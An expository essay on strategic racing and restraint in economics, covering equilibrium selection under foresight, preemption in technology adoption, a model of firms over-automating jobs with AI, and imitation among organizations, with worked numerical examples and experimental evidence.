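A shared expectation of restraint does not end racing in the same way. Suppose every owner is racing, and everyone comes to believe that all will restrain themselves at their next opportunity. The first owner to decide can expect an average restrained share of 1/(2 + *θ*), which is always less than half, so she keeps racing however patient she is and however easily everyone can change. Oyama and colleagues credit this asymmetry to Matsui and Matsuyama. If friction is small enough, a general switch to the risk-dominant strategy can be self-fulfilling, while the opposite switch cannot.

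Many populations begin between these extremes. The table below applies the formula to them, again with a discount rate of 10 percent a year.

| Average length of a commitment | Restrained share from which expectations can lead to universal restraint | Restrained share from which expectations can lead to universal racing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 36% or more | any |
| 5 years | about 44% or more | any |
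| 20 years | about 56% or more | about 89% or less |
| 50 years | about 61% or more | about 78% or less |

Foresight can help restrained owners as well as harm them. If half of the owners restrain themselves and commit for a year at a time, selection and myopic switching both lead to racing, but owners with foresight can end up with either restraint or racing, depending on which they all expect. Longer commitments narrow the range of conditions in which expectations decide the outcome. They also make widespread restraint secure, because nobody can abandon it quickly.

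Matsui and Matsuyama proved that when friction is very small, only the risk-dominant outcome is both *globally accessible* and *absorbing*. An outcome is globally accessible if some perfect-foresight path leads to it from any starting point, and absorbing if a population close to it is bound to reach it. This doesn't imply that patient owners will race, because universal restraint is also a perfect-foresight path as long as everyone expects it to continue. But any loss of confidence could end restraint permanently, even if confidence later recovered.

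Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner (2001), in *Fast equilibrium selection by rational players living in a changing world*, reached a stronger conclusion by letting payoffs drift at random. As the delays between chances to switch disappear, each player ignores what the others are doing and switches to the risk-dominant strategy at her first opportunity, even without a wave of pessimism. When delays are long and changes in payoffs are very small, completely patient players still end up at the risk-dominant outcome, but impatient ones may go along with the majority, so a society that starts out restrained can stay that way.

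### History or expectations

Economists working on trade and development faced the same problem with industries that become more productive as they grow, for instance because suppliers and skilled workers gather around them. A country may end up with a large industry or none, and both outcomes are stable. Many economists assumed that the outcome depended on history. Others thought it depended on expectations, since firms will invest if they believe other firms will.

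In *History vs. Expectations*, Krugman (1989) built a model in which either history or expectations could decide the outcome. Workers choose between an ordinary sector with a fixed wage and an industry whose wage rises with the number of people in it. The older approach, which Krugman traced to Alfred Marshall, assumed that workers gradually move to whichever job pays more today. He pointed out that this is inconsistent, because if workers move only gradually, moving must be costly, and anyone who bears that cost will care about future wages as well. Future wages depend on where other workers go, so expectations matter. The objection also applies to best-response dynamics, in which people change slowly without considering the future.

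Krugman found that expectations can decide the outcome only if

*r*² < 4*βγ*

where *r* is the interest rate, *β* measures how much the industry's wage rises as it grows, and *γ* measures how quickly workers can move. If the condition holds, there is a range of starting points, which he called the *overlap*, from which the economy can go either way depending on what people expect. Outside the overlap, history decides. In his numerical example, *r* is 0.1 and *β* is 1, so the overlap disappears when *γ* falls to 0.0025. The exact condition depends on his simplifications, such as a wage that rises in a straight line, but the reasons for it are more general. People who discount the future heavily care little about what others will do later. If other people's choices hardly affect wages, there is little to form expectations about. And if everyone moves slowly, wages will stay near their present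 level for years whatever people believe.

Self-fulfilling expectations also allow stranger behavior. In a slightly different model, where moving has a small fixed cost, everyone might work in one sector this year and the other next year, only because each expects the others to do so. In Krugman's main model, workers might stay in their present jobs, although the other sector pays more, because they expect a general move into their own sector at some unknown date. He thought most such stories silly but could find nothing in the model to rule them out. These expectations can delay convergence in the main model but not prevent it, because the economy must eventually reach one outcome or the other.

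In 1991 Matsuyama published a related model of people whose choice of career or sector is hard to reverse. Krugman showed when beliefs matter, but not why people should hold one belief rather than another. Matsuyama's work with Matsui gives a reason to expect one outcome over another. In the racing game, pessimism has an advantage, because the belief that others will race can overturn universal restraint, while the belief that others will hold back cannot overturn universal racing.

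### Selection as a slow kind of switching

The two equations without foresight turn out to be closely related. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009), in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*, compared them by looking at the average share that each strategy has held since the beginning, instead of its share at one moment. Under replicator dynamics, the ratio between two strategies' shares depends on the total difference in their payoffs so far. If all strategies start with equal shares, the share of strategy *i* at time *t* is proportional to

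e^(*t* · *f*ᵢ(*X*))

where *X* is the average mix of strategies up to that time and *f*ᵢ(*X*) is the payoff of strategy *i* against that mix. As *t* grows, the exponential magnifies even small leads, until almost the whole population is using whichever strategy does best against the average mix. The average meanwhile moves toward what the population is doing now:

d*X*/d*t* = (*x* − *X*)/*t*

Since *x* is by then close to the best response to *X*, this is almost the equation for best-response dynamics, with 1/*t* in place of *α*. A population changing by selection alone therefore behaves, on average, as if its members had studied the whole record and were switching to the best response to it. Alchian made a similar point when he imagined an onlooker crediting lucky travelers with foresight. But as the record grows, each new year changes the average less. At the same distance from the best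 response, the average moves a fifth as fast after fifty years as after ten.

The connection is useful for games in which selection never settles. In Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Under replicator dynamics the players' strategies cycle forever, but *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) shows that their averages converge on the game's only equilibrium, in which each player shows heads half the time. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) finds that a repeating sequence of strategies is stable under selection if and only if it is stable under best-response switching, so rivals who can't settle under one process may not settle under the other.

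### Owners the equations leave out

All of these results assume large populations, and most assume that players meet in pairs. In an industry with three firms, each knows the others will respond to its actions, so it may hold back today to avoid retaliation tomorrow, as in the theory of repeated games. Encounters among more than two players also complicate the results about risk dominance. Under replicator dynamics, the risk-dominant strategy in a two-player game with two strategies wins from more than half of starting points, but *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* gives an example with more players in which it wins from fewer than half. Oyama and colleagues found a three-player game in which several outcomes can each be reached from any starting point under perfect foresight, so foresight doesn't select one of them.

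Most of the models also keep payoffs fixed. Burdzy and colleagues let payoffs change at random, but owners who race may build something that changes the payoffs of both racing and restraint.

Perfect foresight is a strong assumption because it requires everyone to hold the same correct forecast. Matsui and Oyama relaxed it by allowing players to misjudge the future as long as their forecasts were consistent with others behaving rationally. Oyama and colleagues showed that the same outcome remains stable in games where a strategy becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, such as the racing game.

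Laboratory subjects fit the theory less well. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports a coordination game in which one outcome was both risk-dominant and better paid, yet only half of the subjects chose the strategy that led to it. People who ignore both advantages may also fail to race when the theory predicts they will.

The models also leave out agreements between owners. In the racing game, when owners begin by racing and commit for a year at a time, the others would do best to follow if about 37 percent agreed to restrain themselves, provided that each expected the rest to follow too.

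## Does fear of being second make everyone move sooner?

A baker who has decided to buy a new machine has a reason to wait, because new equipment usually gets cheaper. But if the machine would win customers from the bakery across the square, waiting gives the other baker a chance to buy first. *Preemption* means moving earlier than one would like in order to move before a rival. It depends on foresight, because an owner can only preempt a purchase that she expects.

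### Two bakeries and one machine

Suppose the machine costs $100,000 now and its price falls by a fifth every year. Two identical bakeries each earn $20,000 a year without it. If only one buys, it earns $26,000 a year while the other loses customers and earns $19,000. If both buy, each earns $23,000. Leaving out interest keeps the arithmetic short.

A baker who buys while her rival has no machine gains $6,000 a year. Waiting another year saves her that year's drop in price, about $6,600 between years 5 and 6 and $5,200 between years 6 and 7. So she should buy in year 6, provided her rival doesn't buy first. A machine would then raise her rival's profit by only $4,000 a year, from $19,000 to $23,000, so he waits until year 8.

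In *On the diffusion of new technology*, Reinganum analyzed this kind of choice for an industry of two firms. In a related article, *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology* (1981), she showed that if each adoption makes the next one less valuable, firms adopt one after another, even if they are identical and know everything about the technology. The firms in her model commit to their adoption dates in advance, as if the two bakers had signed contracts for years 6 and 8.

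Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied what happens when firms can move their dates forward. The second baker would prefer the first baker's position and can take it by buying in year 5. The table compares buying first in a given year with buying second in year 8, in thousands of dollars.

| Year of first purchase | Price | Extra profit from being first | Extra price paid | Advantage of being first |
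|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21.0 | 7 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 26.2 | 14 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 32.8 | 21 | 16.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 41.0 | 28 | 24.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 35 | 34.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 64.0 | 42 | 47.2 | −5.2 |

If one baker plans to buy in year 6, the other does better to buy in year 5 than to buy second. Expecting this, the first baker prefers year 4, and the other then prefers year 3. Neither wants to buy in year 2, when the machine is so expensive that buying second is better. The first purchase therefore happens in year 3, at almost twice the year 6 price, when buying first and buying second are worth nearly the same.

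The threat of preemption leaves the baker who buys first $7,000 worse off than if she could have waited safely until year 6. The other baker loses $3,000 because he spends three more years short of customers. Bakers who looked only at this year's sales and prices would not have bought before year 6, so here foresight makes the machine arrive sooner and leaves both bakers poorer.

Each baker would be about $5,000 better off than in the race if both waited until year 9 and bought together. But a baker who broke that understanding by buying in year 6 would gain about $2,200, so it is unlikely to hold. If the lone buyer earned $23,000 instead of $26,000, neither baker would gain by going early, and both could wait until year 9. Fudenberg and Tirole proved a general version of this, in which late adoption by both firms is an equilibrium when the gain from preemption is small enough. They also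 found that the threat of preemption makes adopting first and adopting second equally valuable in an industry of two firms, but not necessarily in a larger one.

So whether fear of being second hurries everyone along depends on how much the first mover takes from the others, and for how long.

### Cash machines, scanners and drive-in theaters

Economists had an early chance to measure this with cash machines, because many banks in separate local markets had to decide when to install the same device. Hannan and McDowell (1984), in *The Determinants of Technology Adoption*, used failure-time estimation to model the chance that a bank without cash machines would install them in the next period, and how that chance varied with the bank's circumstances. Larger banks were more likely to adopt.

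Hannan and McDowell (1987) found that a bank became more likely to adopt automated teller machines once its rivals had done so. In *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure* (1990), they found that banks had some success using the machines to attract competitors' customers. Local banking became more concentrated where large banks adopted them and less concentrated where small ones did.

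These findings show that banks had something to fear, but they are weak evidence of preemption. A bank that installs machines after its rival is responding to a loss, whereas a preempting bank would move first. In Reinganum's model, a rival's adoption also makes the technology less valuable to firms that have not yet bought it, which should slow them down. The banks' reaction fits other explanations, including imitation of banks that seemed well informed.

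To separate the motives, an economist has to estimate what firms would have done without the threat. Schmidt-Dengler's *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2006) did this for MRI scanners in American hospitals. He estimated the profits and costs behind hospitals' decisions from differences in when they bought scanners, how many competitors they had and how much demand there was, then simulated what they would have done under other conditions.

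Schmidt-Dengler separated two effects of competition between hospitals, business stealing and preemption. In business stealing, a hospital counts patients taken from its neighbors as a gain, although the hospitals together gain nothing from the transfer. Competition substantially changed hospitals' adoption dates and profits. Most of the change came from business stealing, and preemption accounted for a significant but small share.

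The bakeries show how business stealing and preemption differ. Someone who owned both would buy one machine in year 7 and the other in year 14, since the second adds only $1,000 a year to their combined profit. Rivals whose purchase dates are fixed in advance buy in years 6 and 8, a change due entirely to business stealing. Preemption then moves the first purchase to year 3. Preemption has a large effect with these numbers, but Schmidt-Dengler's estimates suggest that its effect on hospitals was milder. A hospital may buy a scanner early because patients will come, whether or not it worries about being second.

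Simulations in *The Welfare Consequences of Free Entry in Vertical Relationships* suggest that letting Japanese hospitals and clinics buy MRI scanners freely leads to too many scanners, again because of business stealing. Taxing or regulating the purchases would raise welfare.

*Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* found a larger effect among American drive-in theaters between 1945 and 1957. An early theater could discourage later ones only in mid-size towns, because small towns clearly had room for only one or two theaters and large towns would get several regardless. As the theory predicts, the chance of early entry did not always rise with market size. The estimates imply that strategic motives could increase the number of early entrants in mid-size markets by as much as 50 percent without changing the long-run number of theaters. Entering too soon raised firms' entry costs by about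 5 percent but reduced their value by only about 1 percent.

### Racing in the laboratory

The clearest evidence of preemption comes from an experiment that removed most other motives. In *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010), people watched the value of an investment opportunity move up and down. The value tended to rise, but the opportunity could vanish at any moment. Each person had a private cost of investing, between 50 and 80 points. In groups of three, the first to invest received the value minus her cost, and the other two received nothing.

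In theory, someone with a cost of 50 who has the opportunity to herself should wait until it is worth 75 or 90, depending on how quickly its value tends to rise and how soon it is likely to vanish. With two rivals, she should invest by the time it is worth 60.

Anderson and colleagues tested this with 72 students, who first played alone and then in 600 groups of three. They invested at a median value of 80 or 87 when alone, depending on the setting, and about 66 or 67 when they had rivals. The player with the lowest cost won roughly 80 percent of the time, though she invested at a lower value than she would have without rivals.

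The students' profit margins started at 7 or 8 points, close to what the theory recommends for someone who adds a fixed markup to her cost, and shrank over the 25 rounds of competition, so the students did not learn to hold back with experience. Each round ended with a report of when everyone had tried to invest, so players could see how close they had come to winning. The design makes the motive for preemption as strong as it can be, because coming second is worth nothing, whereas a bank or hospital that comes second still has customers.

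### The AI layoff trap

Companies deciding whether to replace staff with AI may also worry about being second. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that companies would replace too many people even if they foresaw the consequences perfectly. Workers are also customers, so a company that lays people off reduces spending on its own and its rivals' products.

Their model has *N* identical firms, each with *L* workers doing one task apiece. Firm *i* chooses the share of its tasks to automate, *α*ᵢ, and *ᾱ* is the average share across all firms. Its profit is

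*π*ᵢ = Π₀ + *L*(*sα*ᵢ − *ℓᾱ* − ½*kα*ᵢ²)

Π₀ is the firm's profit if nobody automates. The saving on each automated task, *s*, is the wage minus the cost of the AI. The last term is the cost of fitting AI into the business, which rises faster as a firm automates more, because it automates the easy tasks first. A larger *k* means AI is harder to fit in.

The middle term is spending lost to layoffs. Suppose the wage is 1 and a laid-off worker recovers 30 percent of it through a new job or benefits, so her income falls by 0.7. If she would have spent half of that on the industry's products, the industry loses *ℓ* = 0.35 in sales. Every firm sells the same amount at the same price, so each loses 1/*N* of those sales. With five firms, the one that laid her off loses 0.07, and the other four lose 0.28 between them.

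A firm automates until the next task saves no more than it costs. It counts only its own share of the lost sales, so it chooses

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

Firms that maximized their combined profit would count all of the lost sales and choose

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with AI that costs 30 percent of the wage, so *s* is 0.7. If *k* is 1 and there are five firms, each automates 63 percent of its tasks, although the best rate for them collectively is 35 percent. The gap widens as competitors are added. A monopolist would choose 35 percent, while each of a very large number of firms would choose 70 percent.

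Workers lose most from the extra automation. Their total income, including what they recover after losing their jobs, falls by about a quarter at the lower rate and by 44 percent at the higher one. Owners lose from it too. Compared with no automation, profit rises by 6.1 percent of the original wage bill if all five firms stop at 35 percent, but by only 2.2 percent if they all go to 63. Profit would fall below its level without AI if *ℓ* were larger than *s* and AI were easy to install, because every firm would then automate everything and lose more in sales than it saved in wages.

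### Why foresight and agreements fail in the model

Each firm in the model can see exactly how layoffs reduce spending, but this doesn't change its decision. Automating 63 percent of its tasks is a dominant strategy, so a firm does it whether it expects its rivals to stop at 35 percent or go to 63 percent.

This mechanism differs from preemption. The bakers bought early because each expected the other to buy, and a baker who knew her rival would wait could have waited too. Fear of being second plays no part in the basic layoff model. It plays a larger part in an extension where AI also produces more than the worker it replaces, so a firm can take sales from its rivals by automating further. All the firms do this, their gains cancel out, and automation rises above 63 percent while the best shared rate stays the same. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare this to the Red Queen's race, in which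 runners have to keep running to stay in place.

A promise to hold back doesn't help either, because every firm gains by breaking it. If four firms automate only 35 percent of their work and the fifth automates 63 percent, the fifth gains 3.9 percent of its wage bill and each of the others loses 2 percent of its own. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that a firm can't easily check how much work its rivals have automated, and that layoffs are hard to reverse, so retaliation would come too late to repair the damage.

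They also consider a group of firms that can somehow bind its members to the rate that is best for the group. Only a group that includes every firm reaches 35 percent. The table shows the results of their formulas for groups of different sizes among the five firms, with profit gains over no automation given as a percentage of the original wage bill.

| Firms in the agreement | Members' automation rate | Average rate of all five | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
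|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63% | – | 2.2% |
| 2 | 56% | 60% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 49% | 55% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 42% | 46% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 35% | 35% | 6.1% | – |

Members gain from every one of these agreements, but outsiders gain more. A firm that left a group of five would raise its gain from 6.1 to 8.1 percent, and one that left a group of four would raise it from 4.4 to 5.1 percent. A member of a group of three would gain nothing by leaving. If firms could enforce an agreement but could not make anyone join, one among three of the five might hold, and the average rate would fall only from 63 to 55 percent.

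Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task closes the gap completely. With five firms, the tax would be 0.28, equal to the sales the other firms lose from each layoff, and every firm would then automate 35 percent of its tasks. A tax on profits would not change any firm's choice, because a firm that keeps a fixed fraction of its profit still wants to maximize that profit. A universal basic income would raise everyone's spending without changing how much spending each layoff removes.

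### Testing the assumptions

The model has one period, one industry and identical firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call each of these simplifications conservative, meaning that the real problem is probably worse. That is doubtful for at least the single period and the single industry.

The model has a single period, so firms cannot respond to what a rival did last year. Firms that meet repeatedly may hold back to avoid retaliation, although automation is hard to observe, which would weaken that threat. The model also leaves out the time laid-off workers need to find other work. If they eventually recovered 60 percent of their lost income instead of 30, firms would automate 66 percent of tasks and the best shared rate would be 50 percent, so the gap would shrink from 28 points to 16. If they recovered all of it, the gap would disappear, and if they found better-paid jobs, firms would automate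 too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displaced workers may do better over time, but they cite research on earlier layoffs in which workers had large, lasting earnings losses.

The assumption of a single industry matters more for agreements. Workers in the example spend half their income on the products of the industry that employs them, which few real workers do. A laid-off programmer spends money on groceries and rent, but very little on business software. If workers spent 5 percent of their income on their own industry, five firms would automate 69.3 percent of their tasks, and the best rate for them together would be 66.5 percent, so they would gain almost nothing from an agreement. Most of the lost sales would fall on companies in other industries, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out, which makes the total damage larger. But an agreement that covered this damage would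 need members from across the economy, and firms cooperate most easily in small groups.

Larger firms would also have more reason to hold back on their own, because they would bear more of the sales lost to their own layoffs. A firm with 60 percent of an industry's sales would bear 60 percent of that loss and, by the same reasoning, automate 49 percent of its tasks, while a firm with 10 percent of sales would automate 66.5 percent.

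The objection that owners also spend their profit is weaker than it looks. The basic model assumes that they spend none of it on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption, the five firms still automate 58 percent of their tasks if owners spend half their profit on those products.

The main thing missing is a test against data. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that layoffs have not yet reached the scale and speed at which the effect would be easy to detect, and that they have identified a vulnerability rather than an existing crisis. The sign of it would be falling profits in industries where many firms lay people off at once, since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. They suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks.

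### What executives say

Executives' public explanations mostly concern their own costs. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite this alongside press reports that Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI, and that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025, with AI a main stated reason in over half the cases.

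These statements fit the basic layoff model, in which a firm automates because it saves money whatever its rivals do, so they are poor evidence that firms act out of fear. They may also be poor evidence about AI, since a chief executive who has hired too many people may prefer to blame layoffs on technology. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also cite Li, Huang and Shi (2025) for the claim that competitive pressure speeds up adoption. But they earlier describe that study as finding that firms under scrutiny over labor issues invest in AI automation, and that scrutiny is not competitive pressure.

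A survey could separate the motives by asking managers whether they would still adopt AI if their competitors could not. Asking whether they feel competitive pressure would not be enough, because a manager can feel it and still be adopting AI mainly to cut costs. The motive affects how companies respond to a forecast like Dorsey's. It gives companies that are adopting AI to cut costs no new reason to hurry, but those that expect to lose customers to whoever automates first may lay people off sooner, as each baker's expectation brought forward the other's purchase.

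## Do firms look ahead or copy whoever seems to be winning?

The banks that installed cash machines after their rivals may have assumed that those rivals knew what they were doing. Sociologists have long argued that firms often copy in this way. If they do, owners who cannot see competition coming might converge as quickly as owners who can.

### Three sources of similarity

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organizations in the same line of work become so alike. They thought the state and the professions had taken over much of the role traditionally attributed to competition, which favors efficient methods, and that managers were making their organizations more similar by trying to improve them.

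They called growing similarity *isomorphism* and traced it to three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from organizations that a firm depends on. Bakeries that want to supply a hospital all adopt the hygiene records it demands. Normative pressure comes from the professions. Accountants who took the same degree and belong to the same association tend to keep the books the same way wherever they work.

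In the remaining kind, *mimetic isomorphism*, organizations facing uncertainty copy others that seem successful. They may do this deliberately, for instance by hiring consultants to compare them with a competitor, or unintentionally, when a new employee brings habits from her last job.

Uncertainty favors copying because it makes a firm's own calculations less useful. Managers may not understand a new technology, or may not know which of their decisions produced last year's profit. Suppose a baker's judgment about a new kind of oven is right 60 percent of the time. If she instead follows the majority of five equally good bakers who judged independently, she will be right 68 percent of the time. But if four of the five copied the first, she will be right only 60 percent of the time, and she might not be able to tell that they copied. Copying also protects a manager from blame and from falling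 behind, since a mistake that every firm makes leaves none of them worse off than its rivals.

### What firms copy

To test these ideas, researchers have to show that firms copied one another and did not just happen to make the same choice. In *Follow the Leader*, Haveman (1993) studied how organizations decide to enter new markets. She argued that a market attracts more entrants as the number of organizations in it grows, up to a point, after which further growth discourages entry. The first few bakeries to sell coffee make it seem normal for a bakery to do so, but once many on the same street sell it, another would find few customers for its coffee.

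Haveman studied savings and loan associations, American lenders that specialized in home loans, as they moved into other financial markets, and she interpreted their moves as imitation. Barnett, Xiao and Zhou (2021), in *Competition or Imitation?*, use her study as an example of a habit among researchers, who for decades noticed organizations doing similar things and inferred imitation. The inference is risky because, if a change in the law made a market more profitable, lenders would enter it one after another even if none knew what the others were doing.

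Haunschild and Miner (1997), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, asked more precisely what firms copy. They examined which investment bank each buyer hired as its adviser in 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. A buyer might choose a bank because many other firms used it (frequency imitation), because large or successful firms used it (trait imitation), or because firms that used it had done well (outcome imitation). They counted an outcome as good if the premium was low, meaning that the buyer paid little more than the target's market price.

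All three kinds of imitation occurred, independently of one another. Outcome imitation appeared only when the outcomes were very striking, and uncertainty strengthened frequency imitation more consistently than the other two. According to a Stanford University news release, firms sometimes still hired banks associated with expensive deals, which Haunschild attributed to the banks being well known. So buyers learned from one another's results when those results were striking, and otherwise tended to go by popularity and reputation. But some apparent frequency imitation may be sound independent judgment, since a popular bank may also be a good one.

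### Does conformity pay?

Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, combined 234 correlations from 51 studies to measure how strongly each kind of pressure is associated with similarity between organizations. The strength of this association differs between settings, so the table gives the range in which they expected 80 percent of the true correlations to lie.

| Pressure | Correlations | Average | Range |
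|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | 56 | 0.07 | −0.16 to 0.30 |
| Mimetic | 89 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Normative | 39 | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.28 |

These relationships are weak. With a correlation of 0.09, mimetic pressure accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in how far organizations conform. Heugens and Lander described the mimetic effect as the strongest, but its average is no higher than that of the normative effect. It is more consistent, because it was positive almost everywhere while the other two effects were sometimes negative.

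Their breakdown of imitation matches what Haunschild and Miner found. For firms' strategies, the average correlation was 0.08 for copying what is common, 0.07 for copying large or successful firms, and only 0.007 for copying what had produced good results for others. The last figure comes from just ten correlations, but it suggests that firms copy whoever looks successful more readily than they copy what has worked.

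Even these small averages may be too high. More recent studies reported larger effects, and Heugens and Lander suspected that results contradicting the theory had become harder to publish as it became established. Studies that compared organizations at one moment also found larger effects than studies that followed them over time. Heugens and Lander suggested that organizations may become more alike in some periods and less alike in others.

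The remaining 50 correlations measure whether organizations that conform more also perform better. On average they do, with a correlation of 0.23. The link with reputation and public endorsement was smaller but steady, while the link with substantive results, such as stock market value, varied so much that it was probably negative in some settings. In the 2007 paper, Heugens and Lander therefore concluded that conformity brings symbolic benefits, but that the evidence for substantive ones was mixed. In the published article, *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)* (2009), they concluded that conformity improves both symbolic and substantive performance. They also described the influence of social structure on organizations as weak.

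A correlation can't show that conformity causes success, since successful firms may have more money to spend on fashionable methods. Heugens and Lander plausibly suggest that it might, because lenders, regulators and customers may treat a familiar structure as a sign that a firm deserves their support. A firm would then gain by resembling its peers, whatever they did. The same reward could keep restraint in place, because if every respectable bakery closed on Sundays, one that opened might lose its standing.

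### Copying the survivors

A firm that tries to copy what works learns mostly from survivors, because failed competitors tend to disappear. This makes risky practices look better than they are, a problem the management scholar Jerker Denrell analyzed in 2003.

Suppose 100 bakeries borrow heavily to expand and another 100 don't. The cautious bakeries each make a profit of 5. Half of the borrowers make 20, and the other half lose 10 and close. Both groups average 5. But someone who looks only at the bakeries still open sees 50 borrowers making 20 and 100 cautious bakeries making 5, and may conclude that borrowing quadruples profits. If the failed bakeries had lost 16 each, borrowing would have been worse on average, but the survivors would have looked the same.

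The sociologists David Strang and Michael Macy showed in 2001 that copying success can also produce fads. In their computer model, firms disappointed with their own results imitated their most successful peers, and waves of adoption followed even when the new practice was worthless. When many firms' results depend partly on luck, some that have adopted a worthless practice will do very well, and others will copy it. The imitators then get ordinary results, are disappointed, and copy someone else.

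Fads were most robust in the model when the practice helped a little. This makes sense because a modest benefit creates more success stories but is too small to satisfy everyone who copies them. Foresight, or even a careful count of the failures, would slow these fads.

### How copying can destroy profits

In Denrell's account and Strang and Macy's, firms go wrong by misreading what worked for others. Imitation can also ruin firms that observe one another's profits perfectly, because a strategy that works for one firm may stop working when all of them adopt it.

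Fernando Vega-Redondo proved this in 1997 for a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. His firms copy whichever firm earned the most in the previous period, and occasionally make a mistake. If mistakes are rare, the firms spend almost all their time at the competitive outcome, where the price equals the cost of production and nobody makes a profit.

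Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, explain why copying the most profitable firm pushes the price down toward cost. All the firms sell at the same price, so as long as that price is above cost, the firm that produces the most earns the most. The others copy its output, which lowers the price, and the process repeats.

Suppose there are three firms, each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 100 minus total output. If the firms colluded to maximize their joint profit, each would produce 15 units and earn 675. If each chose its best response to the other two, as in the dynamics of Gilboa and Matsui, they would settle at 22.5 units each and earn about 506 each. The table shows what happens if they begin at the collusive outcome, one firm occasionally tries producing more, and the other two imitate whoever earned the most.

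| Step | Price | Profit of the firm that moved | Profit of each other firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All produce 15 | 55 | – | 675 |
| One tries 20 | 50 | 800 | 600 |
| All produce 20 | 40 | – | 600 |
| One tries 25 | 35 | 625 | 500 |
| All produce 25 | 25 | – | 375 |
| One tries 30 | 20 | 300 | 250 |
| All produce 30 | 10 | – | 0 |

The firm that raises its output from 25 units to 30 lowers its own profit from 375 to 300. But it lowers the others' profits to 250, so it looks like the winner and they copy it. Firms that imitate compare their profits with each other's and ignore what will happen to the price when they all do the same.

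The firms are then stuck at 30 each. If one of them cuts its output to 25, the price rises to 15 and it earns 125, while the other two earn 150 each. The others don't copy it because it earns the least, although each firm would earn 375 if they did. A firm that produces more than 30 isn't copied either, because the price falls below cost and the largest producer loses the most.

Producing 30 is the growth-maximizing strategy in this market, since it puts a firm ahead of any rival that produces less. The three firms all reach it without foresight or knowledge of how output affects the price. Each only has to see what the others produced and earned. Selection would also push firms toward 30 if they grew in proportion to their profits.

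Some foresight would have stopped the process at the start. A firm that expected the other two to match its increase in output from 15 to 20 would have seen its profit falling from 675 to 600 and stayed at 15. Customers would have been worse off, because they would have kept paying 55 instead of 10.

### Copying in the laboratory

Huck and colleagues (1999) tested the theory on 120 students in Berlin. The students played in groups of four for 40 periods, with a price of 100 minus total output and a unit cost of 1. Some groups knew the demand and costs and had a calculator that found their most profitable output. Others knew little or nothing about the market but could see what each rival had produced and earned. One further treatment gave players both kinds of information, and another gave them neither.

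Groups became more competitive when players could see their rivals' output and profits, which made imitation possible. They became less competitive when players understood demand and costs, which let them work out a best response. Some players imitated, while others moved toward their best responses.

The students earned about 25 German marks each on average, against the 43 they would have earned if everyone had best-responded throughout. Both figures include 12 marks that players received regardless of what they did, so they earned only about 13 marks from the market itself, compared with a possible 31. In one of the treatments where players saw their rivals' results but did not understand the market, they lost money in almost every period.

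Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition*, varied only what players learned about their rivals. Some saw each rival's actions and profits, and others saw only averages of what their rivals had done. The players who saw more competed harder. Watching rivals closely can therefore speed convergence if people use what they see to copy the leader, and it does not guarantee a way out.

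### Learning to stop copying

Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, a draft of an article published in 2015, ran the game for 1,200 four-second periods, although 40 periods had seemed long enough to see where players would settle. The 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, did not know how output affected profit. They chose their output by clicking on a chart of what everyone had produced and earned in the previous period. They played in pairs or threes and changed partners every 400 periods.

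For the first 50 periods, the students produced well above the best-response level, as in earlier experiments. Output then fell below that level and continued toward the collusive one. The table compares the students' median profits per period with the three theoretical benchmarks.

| | Competitive outcome | Best responses | Collusion | First 50 periods | Last 400 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
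| Pairs | 10 | 40 | 69 | 23.7 | 68.5 |
| Threes | 10 | 23.3 | 49 | 16.5 | 26.7 |

Pairs ended up colluding almost perfectly. Groups of three went only part of the way, and they differed much more from one another.

To find out how this happened, Friedman and colleagues estimated how players adjusted their output from one period to the next. In pairs during the first 50 periods, players who had produced less than their rival closed about 59 percent of the gap, while those who had produced more hardly moved toward the rival, as we would expect if players were imitating the more profitable firm. By the last 50 periods, players had switched to matching each other, closing at least about a third of the gap whether they had produced more or less than their rival. They also tended to repeat a change in output if their profit had risen and to reverse it if their profit had fallen.

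A firm can expect to gain more from producing less if its rivals will match the cut. In the example with three firms, suppose all of them are producing 30 and earning nothing, and each will match any change the others make. A firm that cuts its output to 25 earns 375 once the other two follow. Each firm earns 600 when all three produce 20 and 675 when they produce 15, but cutting further would lower their profits. If one firm went back from 15 units to 30, it would earn 900 for one period, then nothing once the others matched it.

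Friedman and colleagues found that some groups gave up imitation more or less together. In others, one player led by cutting her output, which showed her rivals that higher profits were possible.

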